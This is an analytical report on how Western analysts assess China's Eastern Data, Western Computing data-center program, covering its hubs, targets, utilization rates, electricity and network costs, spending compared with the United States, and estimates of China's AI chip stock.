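# How Western analysts read China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program: AI capacity, state oversight and competition with the United States

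## What the program is and what analysts know about it

Eastern Data, Western Computing (EDWC) is a Chinese state program that steers new data centers into eight regions, called "national hubs", and aims to join them in one network so that computing tasks can run wherever capacity is free. The government launched it in full in February 2022. The program aims to process eastern data farther west because China's eastern cities generate most of the demand for computing but are short of land and power, while the interior has both, along with cooler air that makes servers cheaper to cool. *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022), a report on the launch by the state news agency Xinhua, cites an official who likened the program to China's earlier megaprojects that moved water, gas and electricity between regions.

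Western analysts have variously read EDWC as a bid to win an AI race, as wasteful regional policy, and as a possible means of overseeing AI. To judge between these readings, one needs to understand some basic concepts, the program's design, and how limited the evidence is.

### Computing power and how to count it

A data center is a building that houses servers, the powerful computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. AI depends on data centers because a modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and only racks of specialized chips can do the amount of arithmetic needed to produce and use them. Analysts use the word "compute" for both this capacity for arithmetic and the chips that provide it.

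Training produces the model. Computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's numbers until its outputs improve. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a doctor uploads a scan and the model computes an assessment. One answer takes little computation, but a popular service has to produce millions a day.

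Distance affects these jobs differently because of latency, the delay while data travels. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 2,000-kilometer cable from the coast to the interior adds about 10 milliseconds each way. A surgeon operating a robot over the network will notice that delay, as will a high-speed trading firm, but someone training a model for a month will not. The chips inside a training run usually sit close together because they constantly exchange results, but the site can be far from its customers. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) quotes a Chinese standards official who compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane and model training to a delivery truck that can wait its turn. Inference falls anywhere between the two, depending on what the user is doing.

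A country's compute is usually measured in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) equates one EFLOPS with about 250,000 mainstream two-processor servers, or two million laptops. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published the paper and is the original source of most national figures in this field.

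An EFLOPS figure is hard to interpret without its precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits (FP64), while AI work can use 32, 16 or even 8 (FP32, FP16, FP8). The same chip has a higher EFLOPS figure at lower precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense think tank, lists 31 EFLOPS for the Ningxia hub at FP16 and 22.8 for the city of Zhangjiakou at FP32. Ningxia probably does not have more capacity than Zhangjiakou, because its higher figure is for a lower precision.

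Chinese statistics also sort compute into three categories. General-purpose computing comes from servers built on ordinary processors. Intelligent computing comes from AI chips, such as graphics processors, and serves both training and inference. Supercomputing serves science and engineering. CAICT converts all three to FP32 and adds them, so readers need to know the intelligent computing share to work out AI capacity from a national total.

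### From Guizhou to eight hubs

The program partly scaled up work that two provinces had already begun. Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan*, traces the idea to Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with cool weather and plenty of hydropower. In 2011 Li Zhanshu, then a provincial leader and later Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed a new development area there, Gui'an, which went on to attract Huawei, Tencent, Apple and the state telecom companies. Inner Mongolia adopted its own big-data plan in 2016, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*.

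According to Hanso, the phrase "Eastern Data, Western Computing" first appeared in documents from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, in March 2020. At the end of that year, the NDRC, MIIT, the National Energy Administration and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, proposed a nationwide data center system. In May 2021, the same four agencies issued the plan that laid out the hubs. A separate MIIT plan that July set national goals for 2023, including 200 EFLOPS of compute and 60% of data center racks in use. The notice to start building eight hubs, with ten clusters of data centers within them, came on February 17, 2022.

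| Hub | Planned clusters | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Capital region, about 150 km from Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone west of Shanghai; Wuhu | Shanghai and neighboring provinces |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | The two biggest cities of western China |
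| Guizhou | Gui'an | Southwestern province, hydropower |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot, wind and solar |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote city on the Loess Plateau |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Edge of the Tengger Desert |

Only the last four of the eight hubs fit the slogan. Irene and Nick make this their central complaint in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and propose "Eastern Data, 45 Minutes Outside the City Compute" as a more honest name. Huld, in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, an explainer for investors written around the launch, counts three eastern hubs and five western ones, because Chengdu and Chongqing are in the west. But that hub has more than 50 million people, so it hardly matches the empty, windy interior used to promote the program. The four big-city hubs contain six of the ten clusters. The slogan is more misleading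 than the plan, since Xinhua named all eight regions at the launch and reported that data centers in the developed ones would gradually move out of the metropolises.

The planners also assigned the four remote hubs work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup storage, while the big-city hubs kept the services that need quick responses. The western hubs had no special role in AI at this point, and Huld listed AI among the tasks for the eastern hubs, along with finance and telemedicine. That changed in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, when six Chinese government bodies called for concentrating new intelligent computing centers in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry. Hanso treats EDWC as an outgrowth of China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, which did call for AI supercomputing centers. But the hub documents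 of 2021 and 2022 read much more like energy and regional policy than AI policy.

### The 2023 targets and the current plan

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (October 2023) contains the figures that Western writers quote most. It set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of compute in China by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS. It also set a maximum delay for data traveling between hub clusters of 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, which would be 15 milliseconds on the 2,000-kilometer cable described above.

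In December, five authorities, including the NDRC, set a second target for the hubs, which were to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023).

The 300 EFLOPS target covers all of China, while the 60% target for the hubs applies only to new capacity. If a country with 200 EFLOPS adds another 100, the hubs meet their target by taking 60 of the new 100, wherever the original 200 are. Analysts often conflate the two targets. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a network that aims to deliver over 300 EFLOPS with 60% of it in the hub areas, and Hanso likewise presents 300 EFLOPS as the aim of EDWC. A reader who misses the distinction will credit the program with all of China's compute growth and overstate how far it set out to concentrate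 capacity.

The launch documents gave no completion date. The NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) later set a schedule for the broader data system that includes the computing network, with pilots through 2026, coverage of large and mid-sized cities by 2028, and the main structure in place by 2029. They also call for new compute to cluster in the hubs and for a national platform to monitor and dispatch it.

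EDWC is also part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. Wang and Wu report that the plan provides for advancing the program and building an integrated nationwide network. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, connects this to American export controls on advanced chips, reasoning that a country that cannot freely buy better hardware has a strong reason to send work to underused data centers. She also sees Beijing taking back decisions about where to build from local governments that had built without regard to demand. Official accounts still describe the original layout. Science and Technology Daily (2026) counted eight hubs and ten clusters in August, though Xinjiang and Tibet, which were not on the 2022 list, now attach projects of their own to the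 program.

### Who runs it and who builds

The NDRC leads the program with the three agencies that co-signed the hub plan. Since 2023, the National Data Administration, a new body under the NDRC, has handled much of the coordination. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) provides an English version of the new body's founding proposal. Several provinces have also set up leading groups under senior officials. Even more agencies share responsibility for compute policy. The six bodies that issued the October 2023 action plan included the education ministry, the health commission and the central bank, but not the NDRC.

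Companies build the program's data centers. Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?* tallied announced and finished projects up to May 2024 and found that China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, led, followed by Huawei. Alibaba and Tencent, which together with Huawei held around three quarters of China's cloud market, invested comparatively little in the hubs. This matters for any argument about AI because the firms building the data centers are mostly not the ones training the best-known models.

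It is unclear how much has been spent on the program. The head of the National Data Administration said that direct investment in the hubs had exceeded 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024 and had drawn in a total of more than 200 billion. Stokols rounds the first figure to 44 billion and describes it as government money, while Hanso cites it as an example of combined public and private funding. Estimates for the program as a whole also conflict. Sinocities cites an NDRC estimate of 400 to 500 billion yuan, while *China's Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*, a 2022 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) commentary, gives around 400 billion *per year*.

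### What analysts work from

Such confusion is common because nearly all analysts depend on the same few Chinese sources. Policy papers are reliable evidence of what the agencies want. The statistics need more care, because CAICT estimates total computing capacity from sales rather than by counting machines. For each of the last six years, it multiplies the number of servers or AI chips shipped by their average performance that year, then adds up the results, assuming that a server lasts six years. The method counts an idle or unopened server the same as a busy one.

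CAICT also publishes more than one total for China's computing power. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* gives 140 EFLOPS for computing infrastructure in 2021 and 202 EFLOPS for the devices shipped over six years. This difference may explain why the ministries set a goal of 35% for the intelligent share by 2025, when CAICT had put that share above 40% as early as 2020. The goal makes sense only if the ministries were counting from a different base.

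Press reports add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because some rely on Chinese state sources. The Star's *Tech war* (2024), a story about a glut of data centers, takes its national total from CAICT and its usage rate from the State Information Centre, which is under the NDRC. Irene and Nick, though skeptical, also rely on CAICT data and Chinese state newspapers.

Catalogs of facilities provide more concrete detail. One is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP. Another, the Sinocities tally, draws on news and government websites. Like those sources, it mixes completed projects with planned ones, and local governments like to announce projects. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) covers a narrower subject in more depth, with case studies of a school's "smart campus" and of China Telecom's operations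 in Xinjiang. For comparisons with the United States, analysts such as those at CSIS use chip shipments and estimates of the installed base. This avoids relying on the Chinese totals but reveals little about where in China the chips ended up, so it is of limited use for judging the hubs.

Much of the Chinese material reaches English readers through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET translated the CAICT white papers of 2021 and 2022, the October 2023 action plan, the data infrastructure guidelines, and MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), a notice inviting companies and institutes to work on 22 compute technologies by 2026. It appears to have published little analysis of EDWC. When its translation manager, Ben Murphy, wrote about the new five-year plan for the DigiChina forum, he discussed the role of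 companies in innovation, not compute.

The translations are careful and preserve key Chinese terms so that readers can check them, but they should be used with some caution. The 2022 white paper took eighteen months to appear in English, a long time in this field. The cover note to the 2021 paper gives China's compute in "exabytes", a unit of storage, where the text has EFLOPS. A more serious problem concerns the action plan, which calls for close scrutiny of new projects in areas where the *shangjialü*, the share of rack space with equipment in it, is below 50%. The CSET text translates the term as "availability rate", and Huld, apparently faced with the same word in the hub approvals, explained it as the degree to which a data center is up and running. Readers could therefore mistake an official warning about half-empty buildings for a technical standard for reliability.

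CSET itself describes EDWC only briefly, in a translator's footnote, as building computing power in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, to support data centers on the east coast. This description follows the program's slogan and omits the four hubs around the big cities.

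## Does the program strengthen China in an AI race?

Western analysts have given three main answers. Some think the program does strengthen China, and want the United States to respond on the same scale. Others think it mostly leaves poor provinces with debt and half-empty buildings. A third group sees plenty of waste but expects China to gain from the program anyway.

### Three readings

Strider and SCSP make the fullest case that EDWC is part of a strategic drive. They found 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, about half of them already operating. They listed 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, which came to 856 organizations once the companies' direct parents were added. Of these, 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or entities under US restrictions. One center in Chengdu openly promotes products for the armed forces, including drone development and a military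 database system. Strider and SCSP conclude that the buildout is a state campaign rather than a market trend, and they urge a "whole-of-nation response" from the United States.

Their test for a military tie is broad. A company meets it by registering as a supplier to the military or by having a restricted company as a customer, and neither fact shows that a data center does military work. But counting companies gives a small supplier the same weight as Huawei. Hanso finds military ties at six of the 25 companies he counts as EDWC investors, including Huawei and all three state telecom companies. Measured by capacity, the share held by companies with such ties is probably well above one in ten.

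C4ADS argues that EDWC endangers people inside China by creating the conditions for large-scale digital surveillance. It also notes that local officials often cite central programs to justify their own projects, which helps explain why data centers have spread in Xinjiang, outside the eight hubs. The evidence for the surveillance claim is thin. In one of its cases, a school's surveillance system cost 796,900 yuan (about $113,000) and consisted largely of 15 face-recognition devices and ten desktop computers with ordinary graphics cards. A school can run such a system without a national computing network, and C4ADS warns readers not to generalize from its cases.

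MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, sees the national computing network as a neglected part of China's push for self-reliance in AI, a strategic reading that does not depend on military links. Beijing has long been good at building infrastructure and hopes to use that strength to organize the huge amounts of computing power that training AI models requires.

Critics of the program start with local politics. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, mainly blames provincial officials, who handed out subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to attract investment and raise GDP. Shaanxi, which is not one of the program's hubs, built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. Xi Jinping has asked local leaders whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The commentary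 compares the result to China's property bubble. It cites a count of nearly 150 intelligent computing centers in operation by late 2024, with almost 400 more planned or under construction, and warns that poorer provinces could be left with the debt.

The middle view has a broad and a narrow form. In the broad form, Chan, Smith and colleagues expect state support to speed up China's progress through research funding, talent, subsidized compute and applications. Their paper, *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, is a reprint of "Full Stack" (2025) from the American think tank RAND. RAND's summary acknowledges "some waste and conflicting priorities" but expects China to remain a close competitor. This judgment covers all of Chinese AI policy, from chips to apps, so it supports EDWC only indirectly.

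Hanso, who writes about EDWC itself, documents empty racks and poor connections, yet credits the program with more capacity, cleaner power and more efficient buildings. He reports that 246 "green" data centers use 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, against a national average of 1.5 in 2021. This comparison favors the program because it compares a selected group with all data centers. Stokols also takes a middle position. He doubts that the buildout will rival the American one, but thinks that planning it together with renewable energy will make it sustainable.

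### Where the data centers are

Irene and Nick base much of their argument on a 2025 CAICT ranking of provinces by how many of the country's chips they have. Hebei, the province around Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, two of the four remote hubs, are fourth and fifth. The rest of the top ten are Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. The other two remote hubs, Gansu and Ningxia, do not appear. Eight of the ten are in hub regions, but only two of those are remote, so a high share of capacity "in the hubs" would not prove that computing has moved west.

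However, the ranking is already dated. According to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, reaching 363 EFLOPS in August 2026. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives the national total for intelligent computing as 2,185 EFLOPS in June. Inner Mongolia has about a sixth of that total if the two figures are comparable, which is uncertain because neither source states the numerical precision used. Ma's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, locates the largest data center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with smaller ones around Shanghai and in Guangdong.

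AI developers have started moving into western China. *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026), China Money Network's summary of a CNBC TV18 story, names DeepSeek and Z.AI among the companies coming to Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, to build giant data centers. Up to 2024, most builders in the hubs were telecom companies, so the arrival of AI developers weakens the charge that western China has only storage and spare racks.

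This does not completely refute Irene and Nick, who argue that companies build where they can still reach a big city's customers and skilled staff. Ulanqab is less than two hours from Beijing by high-speed train. They also cite a 2021 survey that found that 87.5% of data center workers were in north, east and south China. This figure makes the remote hubs look worse off than they are, because "north China" in Chinese statistics normally includes Inner Mongolia. The shortage of technicians is a more serious problem for Gansu or Guizhou.

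One reader replied on ChinaTalk that the policy was never about moving every data center. The reader argued that "the west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions in general, and that the aim is to match each kind of computing task with the place best able to handle it. Strider and SCSP, who have no interest in defending the program, likewise point out that the plan does not simply call for computing eastern data in the west. The reader is right about the plan, as the list of hubs shows, and this answers the accusation that EDWC is "fake", but not the complaint about overbuilding, which the reader accepted as a real risk.

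### How full they are

Some utilization figures measure how much rack space is filled, and others measure how busy the installed servers are. Irene and Nick give an example where both were low. An intelligent computing center in one western city had equipment in less than half of its rack space, and the installed servers ran at under 30% of capacity. The center was therefore using less than 15% of its planned capacity, while costing more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

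Other figures from western China are not much better. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that in 2025 reported rack utilization of 34–41% in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. The association found that many western data centers were mostly storing data, and analysts had begun to joke about "Eastern Data, Western Storage". The Strategist mentions rates as low as 20–30% at some western sites but doesn't specify the measure. All of these figures are far below the government's goal of 60% for 2023.

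The most recent figure is higher. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Ulanqab's main industrial zone has built 720,000 racks and has 460,000 in operation, or about 64%. This rate is unlikely to be typical, since Ulanqab is the showcase of the boom and the report comes from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The rate also doesn't measure how heavily the servers in those racks are used. Still, a remote hub can evidently find customers when AI companies want to be there.

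China can have many empty racks and still be short of AI capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis study that tracks more than 1,000 facilities, attribute this to the industry's history. Chinese data center operators began by renting space to many small customers, whereas American operators built whole campuses for a few giant ones, and AI companies want campuses. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. Some of the empty racks may also hold the wrong chips for AI. A Chinese trade newspaper quoted by Irene and Nick found in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing, and Hanso describes jobs written for AI chips that fail when they are sent to a center with only ordinary processors. A low national utilization rate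 is therefore good evidence of waste, but it doesn't show that AI developers have compute to spare.

Officials have begun to change the incentives. Hanso reports that Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment, and China Money Network reports that large projects need national approval before construction. These changes do not undo the cost of the early rush. The Strategist calls Guizhou the clearest failure, saying its data centers have made no profit despite large subsidies, though Irene and Nick name the same province as a possible winner. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) gives a more mixed account, in which residents welcomed better jobs and infrastructure, but researchers saw limited economic benefits and the heavily indebted province was still building.

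### What cheap electricity is worth

The NDRC justified EDWC partly by saying that electricity can account for 70% of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick counter with their colleague Aqib Zakaria's estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt facility over three years. Both figures can be true, because operating costs exclude the building and the chips. Together, they would put operating costs at about 7% of the total.

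The Strategist reports that solar power costs as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Paying the lowest price instead of the highest would cut the electricity bill of Zakaria's facility by 56%, but would reduce its three-year cost by less than 3%. The savings would be a larger share of the cost of an older data center with cheaper servers, which was the typical kind when planners designed the program.

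Sending data west can easily cost more than this. According to Hanso, a private line that carries one gigabit per second rents for about 160,000 yuan a month, which for some tasks is 75% of the total cost. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou before it turns toward the coast. The cost matters less when the data only has to be sent once. Such a line can move nearly 11 terabytes a day, so a developer who needs to send 50 terabytes of text to a training site will be done in five days and can then compute for months. A company that processes fresh video around the clock has to pay for the line the whole time, and probably for several lines.

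The cost argument against the program is strong for a company choosing a site, but companies may be unable to get enough power in the east at any price. China Money Network expects electricity quotas, as well as high prices, to limit growth around Shanghai. The state also has its own reasons for wanting data centers in the west. Wind and solar farms there often have to shut down because the grid cannot use their output, and The Strategist puts the loss at more than 30% in places. Ma notes that the June 2026 energy plan treats compute as a source of electricity demand and calls for connecting it directly to clean power. The program could be worthwhile as energy policy even if it saves AI companies very little. For now, though, data centers use only 1.68% of China's electricity, so they can absorb only a small part of the surplus.

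### Did the program help train DeepSeek's model?

Hanso writes that EDWC's computing power "facilitates DeepSeek's training and inference" and points to the Wuhu cluster. This claim would tie the program directly to China's best-known AI success, a company whose R1 model startled American investors and politicians in January 2025.

His source does not support the claim about training. It is a notice from Wuhu's data bureau about the model's launch in the city, dated February 17, 2025, weeks after R1 became famous. Hanso's own table of investors lists DeepSeek under "model deployment". DeepSeek publishes its models, so any data center with suitable chips can run a copy without having helped train it. Wuhu also belongs to the Yangtze River Delta hub, so even training there would not have been western computing.

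The notice is evidence of inference, which is useful even without training. Hanso mentions that Qingyang's city government uses DeepSeek for public services, and that EDWC facilities support an AI system that monitors the hygiene of rice noodle vendors in Changsha. If DeepSeek later trains models in Ulanqab, the link to the program will be much stronger.

### The arms-race argument

The argument for an American response is roughly that the Chinese state is building compute to win at AI, that the side with more compute will have the better AI, and that the United States must therefore match China's effort. Anyone who makes this argument needs to show that the Chinese effort is large by American standards and that both countries are pursuing the same goal.

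The best-known figure for the program's size, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), comes from a Bloomberg report of June 2026. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), Beijing was drafting a plan to spend that amount over five years on a national network of AI data centers. State telecom companies would run most of it, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, when they presented their guidelines for national data infrastructure, though many readers took the 2026 report as a sudden escalation.

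China's plan to spend $295 billion over five years averages $59 billion a year. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By June, The Next Web put the figure for American firms at about $725 billion, and Trivium China put it at $760 billion. The American companies thus planned to spend 11 to 13 times as much per year, and China's five-year total is less than half their budget for 2026.

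This comparison sets a Chinese government plan against American private spending and leaves out spending by Chinese companies. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that pace they would spend $80 billion a year, more than the state plan's $59 billion. Adding the two figures reduces the American lead to around five to one, without counting ByteDance, which Everlyn and colleagues consider the largest Chinese spender.

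In July 2026 the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This newer official figure equals $589 billion, or about $118 billion a year, and still puts the United States ahead by roughly six to one. It already includes a good deal of private spending, so adding private spending separately would count some of that money twice.

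Some of the remaining gap reflects prices and accounting. Chinese data centers are cheaper to build, and Everlyn and colleagues find that China routinely completes a 100-megawatt facility in under a year. Its grid companies also plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan by 2030, which none of these totals include. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies spend less partly because they rely heavily on state-backed data centers. The American totals also cover everything the companies build or buy, not only AI. None of these adjustments is likely to close a gap of five or six to one. China's program is large and growing fast, but its spending is still well behind that of the United States.

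Analysts disagree about whether the two countries want the same thing. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said China is running "several different AI races": to make models efficient, to get people and businesses to use them, and to build AI into physical products such as robots and cars. He added that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and AGI counted. Strider and SCSP see preparation for AGI in Chinese policy, but they concede that the central government has no overall AGI policy.

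Chan's account fits EDWC better. A government racing for AGI would put its best chips in a few enormous sites and give them to its strongest developers. EDWC spreads data centers over eight regions, and much of what they run is ordinary cloud computing. This setup is a poor way to train the world's best model but a reasonable way to supply hospitals, factories and city governments with AI. The program could still be harmful from an American point of view. Chan also says that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and they too could benefit from widely available compute.

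Strider and SCSP advise American policymakers to restrict more Chinese companies, work with allies to track Chinese data centers abroad, and control the software that Chinese facilities depend on. None of these measures would add data centers in the United States. Chan supports export controls on advanced chips and thinks they have slowed Chinese developers, but he warns that they also pushed China into a "whole-of-nation effort" to make its own chips. He would put most of America's effort into strengthening its own AI industry.

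## How much AI computing power China has compared with the United States

At the start of 2026, data centers in China probably had as much AI computing power as 1.6 to 2 million Nvidia H100s, the American chips that analysts use as a standard unit. The United States had about seven times as much. Both figures are estimates based on official statistics, sales records and informed guesses about smuggling.

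### Why the official figures cannot be joined

Until the end of 2024, China's main published figure for computing power covered all types of computing, measured at 32-bit precision (FP32). Strider and SCSP cite a CAICT total of 246 EFLOPS for June 2024. An article on a Fujian government website (2025) gives a total of 280 EFLOPS for December, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing.

In 2025 officials began to publish a separate figure for intelligent computing capacity, and it was much larger than before. The Digital China Summit (2025) website gives 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter, and Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, gives 788 EFLOPS for the end of June. China News Service (2026) reports 1,882 EFLOPS at FP16 for March 2026, and Xinhua (2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS for June, also at FP16.

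The eightfold jump in China's reported AI capacity in the first three months of 2025 mostly reflects a change in measurement, so the figures of 90 and 788 are not directly comparable. Part of the jump comes from the change of precision. Strider and SCSP estimate that using FP16 roughly doubles a chip's figure, and the difference can be much larger on AI chips, which have special circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Officials may also have begun to count more machines. Strider and SCSP cite an estimate of 725 EFLOPS at FP16 by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, and the ministry may have adopted a method similar to the one behind that estimate.

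Strider and SCSP's total of 750 EFLOPS combines about 350 EFLOPS at operating sites with about 395 at announced ones, and it counts the full planned size of projects that companies are building in phases. It also mixes figures at different precisions, because the precision was often missing from the sources. Strider and SCSP acknowledge all of this, but still use the total to show that China will far exceed its 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS for AI. By their conversion, that target is about 210 EFLOPS at FP16. The operating sites alone probably exceed it, though by much less than the 750 EFLOPS total does.

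### The "6,000 times" headline

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares the 1,882 EFLOPS with China's machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The 6,000-to-1 ratio implies that the listed Chinese machines together had about 0.3 EFLOPS.

The Top500 ranks individual machines that their owners choose to submit, and China had stopped submitting its best ones. It also measures how fast each machine solves a large set of equations at 64-bit precision (FP64), whereas the Chinese figure adds up the theoretical top speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision (FP16). The article itself warns that the numbers are not directly comparable, and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard.

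Two months later, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced that a Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, was the fastest in the world, at 2.198 EFLOPS. Adding this one machine to the comparison lowers the ratio to below 1,000, even though China's AI capacity had grown in the meantime. LineShine has no AI chips, and it came only fourth in a test that allows lower precision. All 500 machines on the list together reach 18.74 EFLOPS, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so the list leaves out most of the world's AI computing, American as well as Chinese.

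### Converting EFLOPS into chips

A stock of AI chips can be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second at FP16, or just under 1 PFLOPS. China's 1,882 EFLOPS (1,882,000 PFLOPS) is therefore about 1.9 million H100e, and the June figure is 2.2 million.

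An estimate of smuggling implies a similar total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, puts the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, "roughly a third" of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. The comparison is this report's own inference from separate figures by Epoch AI and the Chinese ministry.

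The official count and Epoch AI's estimate match less closely than they seem to. Epoch AI's estimate is for the end of 2025, when China officially had 1,590 EFLOPS, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026). That is 1.6 million H100e, about a fifth less than Epoch AI's 2 million. The official count may miss smuggled chips, while Epoch AI's ownership data covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but not the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI also compares chips at 8 bits instead of 16, though this makes little difference for the most common ones. Both totals use peak speeds, which no chip sustains in real work. The totals are still close enough to suggest that the FP16 series describes real hardware.

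China's official figure for its AI computing power doubled in the second half of 2025, adding the equivalent of about 810,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, produced around 800,000 in the whole year. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, is about three quarters as fast as an H100, so the company's output alone would not explain the increase. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese makers could account for some of the difference, and officials probably also counted chips that companies had bought earlier.

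### Counting what China bought, made, smuggled and rented

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up China's chips from every source, measured in H100 equivalents. He estimates that China bought about 460,000 legally from Nvidia and AMD, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000 itself, most of them at Huawei, for a total of 1.8 million inside the country. He adds about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, which brings the total to 2.8 million, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He takes the Huawei figures and most of the Nvidia ones from Epoch AI's data, so his count is not independent of Epoch AI's.

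The smuggling estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI began with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then assumed that the known cases were about a quarter of the real total, with a possible range of 10% to 80%, and allowed for allegations that might be false. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, was somewhat higher. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Both later estimates build on the method of CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

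In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated the total from demand and also reached 2.8 million. He estimated that serving chatbots, businesses, video apps and surveillance systems takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. He assumed that chips are busy 55% of the time, which raised the number needed to 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000, then divided by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese AI chips in operation at any moment.

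That last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Corvino's training estimate of 298 million chip-hours a year equals 34,000 chips running continuously. Adding these to the 237,000 and dividing by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half his answer. His guess of 20% could also be far off. The demand estimate therefore lends little support to the supply count, even though the two ChinaTalk writers did not compare numbers until they had finished.

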